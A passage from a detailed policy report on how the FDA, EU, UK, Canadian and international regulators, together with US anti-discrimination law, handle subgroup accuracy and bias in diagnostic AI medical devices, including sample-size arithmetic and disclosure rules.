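The last two groups do not reach the 75% mark set for patients overall. The device may work well for them, but the study cannot show it. If the true sensitivity for Pacific Islanders were 65%, a study with 15 of them would find a statistically significant shortfall from 85% only about 44% of the time, and it would report a sensitivity of 80% or better about one time in six. The rule does not require a powered analysis for Pacific Islanders because the maker has made no specific claim about them, but the label covers every patient over 22.

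The FDA says that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and limit the population it can be sold for. But reviewers can act only on problems they can see in the data. The example's model card, a short standard description of the device, includes a warning that performance in people under 40 may not be fully characterised because they made up only 10% of participants. That is about 2,500 people in the test data, yet the card has no such warning about the 75 Pacific Islanders.

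The best argument for the rule is that testing enough people from every small group would be expensive. If the true sensitivity were 84%, a study would need about 165 Pacific Islanders with the disease for an 80% chance that the lower end of the interval would be above 75%. At 20% prevalence, that means testing about 825 Pacific Islanders. If they made up 0.3% of participants, as in the example, the whole study would need about 275,000 people. A maker could recruit in Hawaii instead, but it would have to recruit separately for every other small group. Some makers would respond to the expense by limiting the label to the groups they had studied or dropping the product.

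Small samples can also reveal a large problem, as Pahar and colleagues showed in Sheffield with about 50 healthy volunteers from each community. "Reasonable numbers" can therefore be enough to measure false alarms fairly well, but missed cases much less well, because few members of a small group have the disease.

The rule's main weakness is that a company that wants to advertise equal accuracy in Black patients has to pay for a study that can prove it, while a competitor that makes no claim can sell to the same patients without one. The FDA could reduce the problem without requiring full statistical power for every group. It could state how wide an interval may be before a result stops having "meaning and context", or ask makers to mark a result as unresolved when the group is too small, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends. Individual reviewers currently make this decision, and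 they can ask a maker for more information during the review.

### Labels, model cards and public summaries

Device regulations require labelling that lets people use a device safely for its intended purpose. The FDA suggests that makers of AI devices could meet this requirement partly by describing the model and its performance. It recommends that the labelling give the source and size of the training and test data, the demographic make-up of the training data, accuracy with confidence intervals, and results for important subgroups. If users can change the device's cut-off score, the labelling should give subgroup results at each setting. It should also state limitations too minor for a formal warning, such as having only a few training cases of a rare form of the disease.

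The FDA cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk, including one caused by poor performance in a subpopulation, may not be enough to control it. A warning that a test misses half the cases in one ethnic group would not make the test safe for that group.

A model card presents much of the same information in a short, standard form. The FDA's suggested version covers the intended users and patients, accuracy, known biases and failure modes, and groups poorly represented in the training or test data. It also covers how a hospital can check the device on its own patients. In the FDA's example, a hospital runs the software on some of its patients for a month and measures the results before using it for everyone. The card is optional, and the FDA does not require a particular format.

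Most authorised devices must have a public summary. For a 510(k), the regulation requires the summary to include enough detail to explain why the FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate. The applicant may instead file a statement promising to supply safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. The FDA's draft guidance goes further than the regulation for AI devices, recommending that the summary include the size and source of the training and test data, the demographics of both datasets and of the intended use population, how the maker kept the datasets separate, how certain the predictions are, and how the maker will update the model.

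The FDA lists accuracy by subgroup among the recommended contents of the labelling but not of the summary. Its example summary does include tables by race, age, hospital and brand of heart monitor, but none by sex, the first trait on the FDA's own list of subgroups. These tables give only sensitivity and positive predictive value, so a reader could not tell directly whether the device wrongly flags healthy people more often in one group than another. A maker that copied the example exactly could therefore omit the false positive rate, on which the Sheffield models performed so unevenly.

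### What is law and what is advice

The law requires developers to show safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence, but most of the recommendations above are only advice. Companies still have reason to follow them, because ignoring advice from the agency that decides their applications risks questions and delay. This pressure is hard to measure because the correspondence between the FDA and applicants is mostly confidential.

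The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires sponsors of certain device studies to give the FDA a diversity action plan, which states their enrolment goals, the reasons for them and how they intend to meet them. The requirement applies only to studies that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. The FDA published a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month after a court order. The FDA then missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version. Unless it has issued the guidance since, the requirement does not yet apply.

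Even if it were in force, the duty would probably not apply to many diagnostic AI studies. The statute exempts studies of non-invasive diagnostic devices when doctors confirm each diagnosis by an established method, and much research on scans, heart traces and voice recordings fits that description. A diversity plan also covers only enrolment, so a sponsor could recruit exactly the patients it promised and still have too few cases in a group to measure sensitivity there.

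Two older FDA guidance documents cover the evaluation of device study data by sex (2014) and by age, race and ethnicity (2017). The January 2025 draft guidance refers manufacturers to both. They apply to all kinds of devices and are not binding.

Federal statute provides for predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get permission in advance for specific changes to its device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original 510(k), De Novo request or application for premarket approval.

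Such a plan could help a poorly represented group by letting a maker arrange in advance to retrain its model once it had collected more cases from, say, women under 50, provided the label already covered them. It could also do harm if it tested only average accuracy, because retraining can improve the average while making results worse for one group. A careful plan would set a minimum accuracy for each group that every new version had to meet.

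The FDA had not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices by October 2026, and the final text may differ from the draft. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA made finishing the guidance a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began that month, and took comments on its priorities until 30 November. Guidance on pulse oximeters, which can overstate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, is on a lower-priority list that the FDA will work on if it has the resources. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, called for transparency, consistent outcomes for patients and strong oversight in its comments on the AI draft.

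### Generative AI and the trade between evidence and monitoring

Most of the FDA's advice suits software that gives a fixed type of answer, such as "disease likely" or "disease unlikely". Generative AI writes free text or creates images, so it can give different answers to the same question, and no study could cover everything a patient might ask it. The FDA has cleared at least one device with a generative component, UpDoc, in December 2025. UpDoc converses with patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it.

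On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that the agency is not addressing whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in the paper.

The FDA would judge risk on two scales, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the second is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high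 risk, even though both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Software for patients may rate higher than software for clinicians because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

Developers would provide evidence in two stages before sale. The first is competency testing, which the FDA compares to how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Developers would run large numbers of test cases through the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it. The Innolitics commentary lists ten skills to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently across subgroups. The FDA's subgroups cover dialects,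 accents and literacy levels as well as demographics. Independent experts would mark the answers, though the FDA leaves room for another AI model to do so if it is equally independent.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check whether the results hold up in real care. The FDA lists five methods in increasing order of rigour:

1. running the device on past patients' records;
2. running it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from staff;
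3. testing it on actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its answers on real cases;
5. conducting a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. Where a question has no single correct answer, developers could compare the device's performance with that of a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician. The FDA acknowledges that these designs may have less statistical power than traditional studies, and asks how large they should be. Study size matters more for subgroups than for the overall result, since a study barely large enough for all its patients will be far too small for a group that makes up 2% of them.

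The most contested idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the competency tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for changes in performance over time. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA does not appear to want a separate standard of evidence for generative devices, and that it has not matched its risk ratings to specific amounts of evidence or to the existing device classes.

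Innolitics, which would benefit commercially, strongly supports shifting the burden from premarket studies to monitoring after launch. The firm argues that a premarket study captures one version of the model, in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and spreads the cost over the years when the product earns money. It also argues that an expensive study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, so the shift would give the FDA more evidence.

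The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This dispute is more pressing because monitoring takes place in hospitals and somebody has to pay for it.

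The trade is attractive for small patient groups because monitoring could, over time, answer questions that no affordable premarket study could. A study of 25,000 people might include 15 Pacific Islanders with a disease, but a device that screened a million people with the same mix would reach about 600.

Monitoring a device after sale would show how accurate it is in each group only if someone established which patients were actually ill. In the FDA's heart example, the device clears 696 of every 1,000 people, and 32 of those have the disease. Most people who are cleared never have the heart scan that would reveal an error, so ordinary records would contain the false alarms but few of the missed cases. To measure sensitivity in Pacific Islanders, the maker would still have to scan hundreds of them, regardless of the device's result. Delaying the study until after sale would not reduce the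 number of scans needed, and patients would meanwhile be relying on an unproven device. Repeating the original competency tests would not help either if they contained too few cases from the group. Tracking how often the device flags each group would give a cheaper early warning, provided hospitals record the relevant traits.

Lighter review before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward also depends on the FDA being able to enforce the monitoring. The FDA's January 2025 draft explained that monitoring can be a condition of premarket approval or a special control when the agency grants a De Novo request. For a 510(k), the route most AI devices take, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan unless the rules for that type of device already include one. Unless those rules or the law change, a maker could receive the lighter review and have no clear duty to do the monitoring that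 was supposed to justify it. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI, which would be its first chance to explain how it would close that gap.

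## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and other regulators ask

Companies that sell diagnostic AI in the European Union must meet legal requirements on points where the FDA mostly gives advice. The Medical Device Regulation and a parallel regulation for laboratory tests already require evidence that matches the patients the manufacturer says its product is for. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties to examine data for bias and to disclose accuracy. Those duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a reform that EU legislators are considering could remove most of them before then. None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for any group of patients or a maximum gap between groups.

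### Target populations in EU device law

The Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation, in which it plans, collects and assesses the clinical evidence for its device. The plan must specify the intended target groups, with clear indications and contraindications, and the benefits those patients can expect. The manufacturer must name the same patients in its technical file and instructions for use. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then judges whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's claim, so a manufacturer that claims a broader patient group needs evidence to cover it, as in the United States. The Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding 2020 guidance on evaluating medical software recommends testing the software in its target populations and under its real conditions of use.

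The regulation is more explicit about clinical investigations, which are studies that enrol people to test a device. The plan for such a study must describe how well the participants represent the target population, justify the sample size, with a power calculation where applicable, and identify vulnerable participants such as children, pregnant women or elderly people. The power calculation covers the study as a whole, so it does not require recruiting enough people from a small group. Developers often test diagnostic AI on stored scans or recordings. These studies usually aren't legally clinical investigations, so only the general duty to have sufficient clinical evidence applies.

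EU law sometimes lets a manufacturer rely on clinical data from an equivalent device instead of its own. The equivalent device must have been used in a similar population, "including as regards age, anatomy and physiology". Ethnicity is not on that list, though a notified body could treat skin colour as a matter of physiology for a device that shines light through the skin. The EU rule is stricter than the American 510(k), under which the predicate device may never have been tested on a given group.

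The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that analyses digital images of tissue. It defines clinical performance in relation to the target population and lists the measures manufacturers should report where they apply, including sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Here too, study plans must address how well participants represent the patients the test is for. Neither regulation requires a separate result for each group.

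Little of this evidence becomes public. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and Class III devices. The laboratory regulation requires one for Classes C and D, its two highest. Software that looks for cancer in tissue slides is generally in Class C and needs a summary, but software that looks for cancer in CT scans may be in Class IIb and not need one. Manufacturers of devices in Class IIa and above must also write periodic safety reports that estimate the size and characteristics of the population using the device. For most diagnostic software, these reports go to the notified body and are not published.

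### Data, disclosure and accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that is itself an AI system, or that uses one as a safety component, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic software in Class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while a Class I product assessed only by its maker is not. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the July 2026 amendment left the duties in Articles 10, 13 and 15 largely intact, with the main change being that the rule on sensitive data moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

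Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, tune and test a model. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and as complete and accurate as the developer can make them. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups the system is intended for. The developer must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data and how to fill them.

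A representative sample can still include too few patients from a minority group to measure how well a diagnostic AI performs for them. If 5% of the intended patients belong to a minority, a study of 2,000 people in the same proportions includes 100 minority participants. At 10% prevalence, only 10 of them have the disease, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. On a strict reading of the Act, data this sparse could lack the "appropriate statistical properties" for that group, while a lenient reading could accept them because the sample mirrors the population, which is what "representative" normally means. The Act specifies no sample size, and the European standards that are supposed to supply the technical detail are late.

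Article 10 also lets a developer meet these criteria through a combination of datasets. Read literally, this would allow a developer to put all its minority patients in the training data and none in the test data, leaving accuracy in that group unmeasured. Article 9, on risk management, should limit this because it requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against measures and thresholds set in advance. But the developer chooses those thresholds and is not required to set one for each group.

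Article 10 also requires data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A model trained in Danish university hospitals might meet different scanners and patients with more advanced disease in rural Romania, even if both groups matched on age and sex. Behaviour includes differences that demographic tables miss, such as how people describe symptoms or hold a phone, and is clearly relevant to speech tools. The requirement is broader than the FDA's draft, which names sites and equipment but not behaviour.

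Article 13 governs what the developer tells the "deployer", which in medicine usually means a hospital or clinic. Instructions for use must include the tested level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also give, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system will be used. Developers will be the first to judge when this is appropriate. A developer that found a gap between groups could hardly argue that disclosure was inappropriate, because it must separately disclose foreseeable circumstances that create risks to health. It could more easily justify leaving the information out if it had never measured the gap.

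Annex IV of the Act lists accuracy for specific groups among the contents of the confidential technical documentation, without the words "when appropriate", so notified bodies and national authorities can expect figures that a hospital may not receive. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, and its effect on subgroup data will depend on what the European Commission puts in it.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions. It also requires the system to perform consistently over its lifetime, but not across patient groups. The developer of a chest X-ray model like the one Bissoto and colleagues tested could meet the declaration requirement by reporting only the model's overall sensitivity. Any duty to disclose the gap between Black and white patients would have to come from Article 13.

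### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Measuring accuracy by ethnic group requires data on patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, along with health and religion, and generally forbids its use unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so audits by those traits face fewer obstacles.

Article 4a makes an exception that lets the developer of a high-risk system use special-category data to find and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. The developer must restrict reuse, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. Ordinary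 data protection rules still apply.

The condition about synthetic data should be easy to meet in medicine, because synthetic patients cannot show how a tool performs on real ones. The ban on sharing data with other parties is harder to meet. A single hospital will rarely have the hundreds of patients from one minority with the disease that a precise estimate needs, and the obvious remedy, pooling records, means sharing them. Developers may instead have to send the software to each hospital and combine only the totals. Because the data must be deleted, a developer that retrains its model two years later may need to collect the same sensitive data again to check that the performance gap has not returned.

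The amendment extended the permission to hospitals and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to the developers and deployers of other AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers' own actions can also introduce bias. A hospital could use the permission to check a purchased tool on its own patients, but the new paragraph states that it creates no duty to do so. The EU's two data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for any such data processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to The National Law Review, and the final text kept that requirement.

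Article 4a already applies, ahead of the rest of the high-risk rules, so developers can lawfully audit for ethnic bias now, about two years before the Act requires medical device makers to examine their data for it.

### When the duties begin, and whether they will

The original AI Act would have applied to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, gives AI in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives the same date for devices. High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and exam grading, must comply from 2 December 2027. A few tools may fall into both groups, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and their makers would be unwise to count on the later date.

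A model is also exempt from the new duties if its developer lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design does not change significantly afterwards. A tool launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Articles 10, 13 and 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whenever they were first sold, which may bring in many tools sold to public hospitals. It is hard to tell whether retraining a model ends its exemption, because the Act does not define a significant design change, and its definition of a related term, "substantial modification", leaves out changes that the developer planned at the first assessment.

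The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment forbids any limitation that would lower the overall level of protection. The Commission can probably do little to limit the duties on bias in medical devices, because device law requires manufacturers to specify a target population and pay some attention to representativeness, but not to look for discriminatory bias, as Article 10 does, or to disclose performance by group, as Article 13 does.

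In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that goes much further, revising both device regulations to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Part of it would move the two regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices unless a Commission act brought specific ones back. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 10, 13 and 15 are not among them. Nor is Article 4a, so device makers could lose the permission to use ethnicity data as well as the duty to look for bias.

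Manufacturers object to meeting two sets of requirements for one product. MedTech Europe, their trade association, describes full integration into device law as a single, streamlined path to compliance. The Act already addresses part of the complaint by letting a company keep one technical file and include AI testing in its existing procedures. However, a notified body could still interpret the two overlapping laws differently.

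The case against moving medical devices to Section B depends on what would replace the duties lost. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For devices, Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* reports that the Commission would update the safety requirements in the device regulations, taking the AI Act into account. Without a deadline like the one for machinery, EU law could for a time require no specific check for bias in diagnostic AI.

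Parliament had already tried to make this change through the July amendment. According to Medical Device Network, it voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the device regulations to Section B. But the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed in the negotiations, and devices stayed in Section A.

The dispute has now shifted to the revision of the device laws. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but added changes. Governments agreed their own position on 8 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Their position would streamline the rules for devices that use AI and end routine five-yearly recertification for most products. Notified bodies would then lose one scheduled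 occasion to ask about groups missing from the original evidence. Negotiations can start once the full Parliament adopts its position. If the two sides agree on the move before August 2028, the AI Act's bias duties may never apply to most medical devices.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation took full effect. Great Britain kept its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and have lower risk classes for software than the new EU regulation. It also accepts many devices with a CE mark, so the EU's evidence rules often determine which devices British hospitals can buy. Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations.

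The UK government has examined unequal performance in medical devices more directly than most others. After doctors became concerned during the COVID-19 pandemic about how pulse oximeters performed on darker skin, it commissioned an independent review, *Equity in Medical Devices*, from a panel led by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool. The review reported in March 2024 on optical devices such as oximeters, AI-enabled devices, and scores that predict disease from many genes.

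The panel concluded that bias can enter an AI device at every stage, from the choice of problem to its use in the clinic. It wanted developers to involve a wide range of patients in design and to be open about who is in the data they use for development, validation and monitoring. It also recommended that the National Health Service (NHS) use its buying power to favour equitable devices, and that the government fund regulators to write guidance and prepare for large general-purpose models. Using buying power is perhaps the most practical of these recommendations, because the NHS can refuse to buy products that lack subgroup results without a change in the law.

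The government published its response the same day. It accepted the case for action and reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now asks applicants for approval of new devices to describe how they will address bias. This request is weaker than it sounds because the MHRA does not itself approve most devices before sale. Private approved bodies do that for higher-risk products, and makers of the lowest-risk ones declare their own compliance. The request also sets no standard for applicants' plans to meet.

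The MHRA's current work on AI is mostly preparing for new rules. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, lets developers, regulators and the NHS work through problems with the evidence for real products before the agency settles its policy. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, a University of Birmingham professor, to advise on a new framework. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in October 2026. Neither the Airlock nor the commission's advice requires manufacturers to report accuracy by patient group.

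### Canada and the international principles

Health Canada licenses medical devices above the lowest risk class before sale. Under its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published in February 2025, manufacturers should explain in their applications how their data represent the device's intended patients, the Canadian population and Canadian clinical practice. They should also describe how they looked for and managed unwanted bias. A manufacturer relying on European or American data would have to consider whether its results apply in Canada, a question the FDA also raises about foreign data.

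In its guidance, Canada's regulator also asks applicants to apply the Canadian government's "sex and gender-based analysis plus". The "plus" refers to other parts of a person's identity, such as race, ethnicity, age and disability, and to how these combine. The guidance is therefore unusual in allowing for groups within groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. But it has no rule for choosing which of the many possible combinations to test, and it is not binding.

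The International Medical Device Regulators Forum brings together regulators including those of the United States, the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and Australia. In January 2025 it published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, building on a set the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued in 2021. Three of the principles concern subgroups. Datasets used in clinical evaluation should be large enough and should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, gender, race and ethnicity. Test plans should be statistically sound and consider important subgroups. Users should receive clear information, including how the model performs in appropriate subgroups.

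These principles broadly match most of the FDA's draft but are less detailed. They give no number for "adequate size", and the forum has no power to enforce them. They are useful because they show that regulators in several countries recognise subgroup testing as ordinary good practice. A company therefore can't easily dismiss a request for it from one of these regulators as unusual. A notified body can also cite the principles when it judges whether evidence is sufficient under a binding law that says little about subgroups.

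The table compares these documents with the FDA's draft.

| Document | Binding? | Traits named | Powered analysis for each group? | Publication of subgroup results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | None in general; age, anatomy and physiology when relying on an equivalent device | No | No; general summary for implantable and Class III devices only |
| EU In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation | Yes | None in general; study plans must identify vulnerable participants | No | No; general summary for Classes C and D only |
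| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 13 and 15 | Yes, for devices from 2 August 2028 unless the law changes | None; refers to "persons or groups of persons" | No | No; given to deployers "when appropriate" |
| UK equity review and government response (2024) | No | Mainly ethnicity, sex and social disadvantage | No | No; the review urges openness about data |
| Health Canada guidance (2025) | No | Sex, gender and other identity factors such as race, ethnicity, age and disability | No | No |
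| International regulators' principles (2025) | No | Age, sex, gender, race and ethnicity, as examples | No; "adequate size" | No; recommended for users |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | No | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment | Only for a specific claim about a group | No; recommended in labelling |

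## What hospitals and clinicians must check, and software that escapes device review

Device regulators judge products, but mostly other laws govern how hospitals use them. In the United States, the main one is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to the tools clinicians use to make decisions and requires hospitals to look for tools that may discriminate. As of December 2026 the regulation has not been repealed, although the federal government now rejects much of the legal reasoning behind it.

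### The duty to look for discriminatory tools

Section 1557 covers hospitals, clinics, medical practices, nursing homes, insurers and state Medicaid agencies, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Few US providers now fall outside Section 1557, which the 2024 rule extended by treating Medicare payments as federal financial assistance for the first time, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted.

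The regulation covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to neural networks. This includes AI devices that the FDA has authorised, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use* (2024). The regulation does not cover software for scheduling, staffing or medical coding, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

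The regulation prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of these tools. Hospitals also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

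The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces these requirements. Its open letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), explains "reasonable efforts". A hospital could read the published research on a tool, ask the vendor what inputs it uses, or keep a register of its AI tools. To reduce a risk, it could train staff, let them override the tool, audit the tool's real-world performance, or tell patients about it. None of these steps is compulsory. The office judges each case on factors such as the provider's size, what was known about the tool at the time, whether the provider had customised it, and what the developer had disclosed. It would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It sets no accuracy standard for any group and no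 timetable for rechecking tools.

The letter's clearest example is an equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. US patients generally qualify for the kidney transplant waiting list at 20 or below, so raising a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9 could keep them off the list when a white patient with the same blood test result would qualify. The office suggested switching to the newer equation, which leaves race out.

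That equation takes race as an input, which makes it easy to identify. Most image-reading AI does not. The chest X-ray model that Bissoto and colleagues tested performed differently in Black and white patients, but if such a model receives only the image, none of its inputs "measures" race. Read literally, the duties to identify and mitigate would not apply to it, and only the general ban would. A tool that takes the patient's age as an input is covered by both duties, and the hospital must then reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, apparently on any of the six grounds. A vendor could remove its product from both duties by deleting the age input, which would not help the patients it serves badly.

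The Office for Civil Rights has not kept to the literal reading. Its letter also gives the pulse oximeter as an example of a tool that may require mitigation, even though an oximeter works by shining light through a finger and does not use race as an input. The office's reading protects patients better, but the wording of the regulation would support a hospital that contested it.

Leaving race out of a tool also doesn't guarantee fairness. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ignored race and predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from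 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Where the duty stands in late 2026

The federal retreat concerns disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Almost every accuracy gap in diagnostic AI is an unintended effect of this kind. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcement of all statutes and regulations to the extent that they rest on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The Department of Justice (2025) then removed the theory from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect.

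HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals and universities to balance numbers by race. Critics object that patients can rarely prove intent. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, said of the Justice Department's rule that the old protections had let communities challenge delayed treatment and reduced access to care without proving intent. The objection is strong for software, because a model has no intentions, and the people who bought it may not know that it was trained on too few patients from one group. HHS will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination.

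LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the gender identity provisions of the 2024 Section 1557 rule, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability. So 45 CFR 92.210 remains in force, but its meaning is disputed.

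One reading is that little has changed. The duties to identify and mitigate require action, so a hospital that never examined its tools has breached them whatever its intent. On the opposite reading, "risk of discrimination" covers only intentional discrimination, so an accidental accuracy gap carries no such risk and there is almost nothing to mitigate. The 2025 letter plainly assumed the broader meaning, but its author left office with the previous administration ten days after signing it. The present leadership is more likely to prefer the narrower one. The office used Section 1557 against a medical school in September 2026, when HHS (2026) announced findings that Duke's admissions had violated both it and Title VI.

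Patients cannot easily fill the gap by suing. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, and Section 1557 uses the enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and three other statutes. Courts have disagreed about how far that limit applies to Section 1557 claims.

The change also affects how a hospital may correct a gap it finds. One of the provisions HHS removed in July had let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. A hospital that lowered a cancer tool's cut-off only for Black patients, to find more of their cancers, would now run more legal risk than in 2024. Measuring the tool's accuracy by race is much safer, because it changes nobody's treatment.

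### The disclosure rule that is about to lapse

Hospitals can identify risky tools far more easily if vendors have to describe them. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required companies that sell certified electronic record systems to do so. Certification is voluntary, but the main vendors all seek it because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

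HTI-1 applied to predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that a vendor supplied as part of its certified system. The vendor had to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's removal, summarises them as who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the vendor would maintain it. The attributes included the vendor's approach to reducing bias and measures of the tool's validity and fairness in test data. Vendors could mark results from outside data as unavailable. The rule did not cover tools that a hospital built itself or bought separately from another company.

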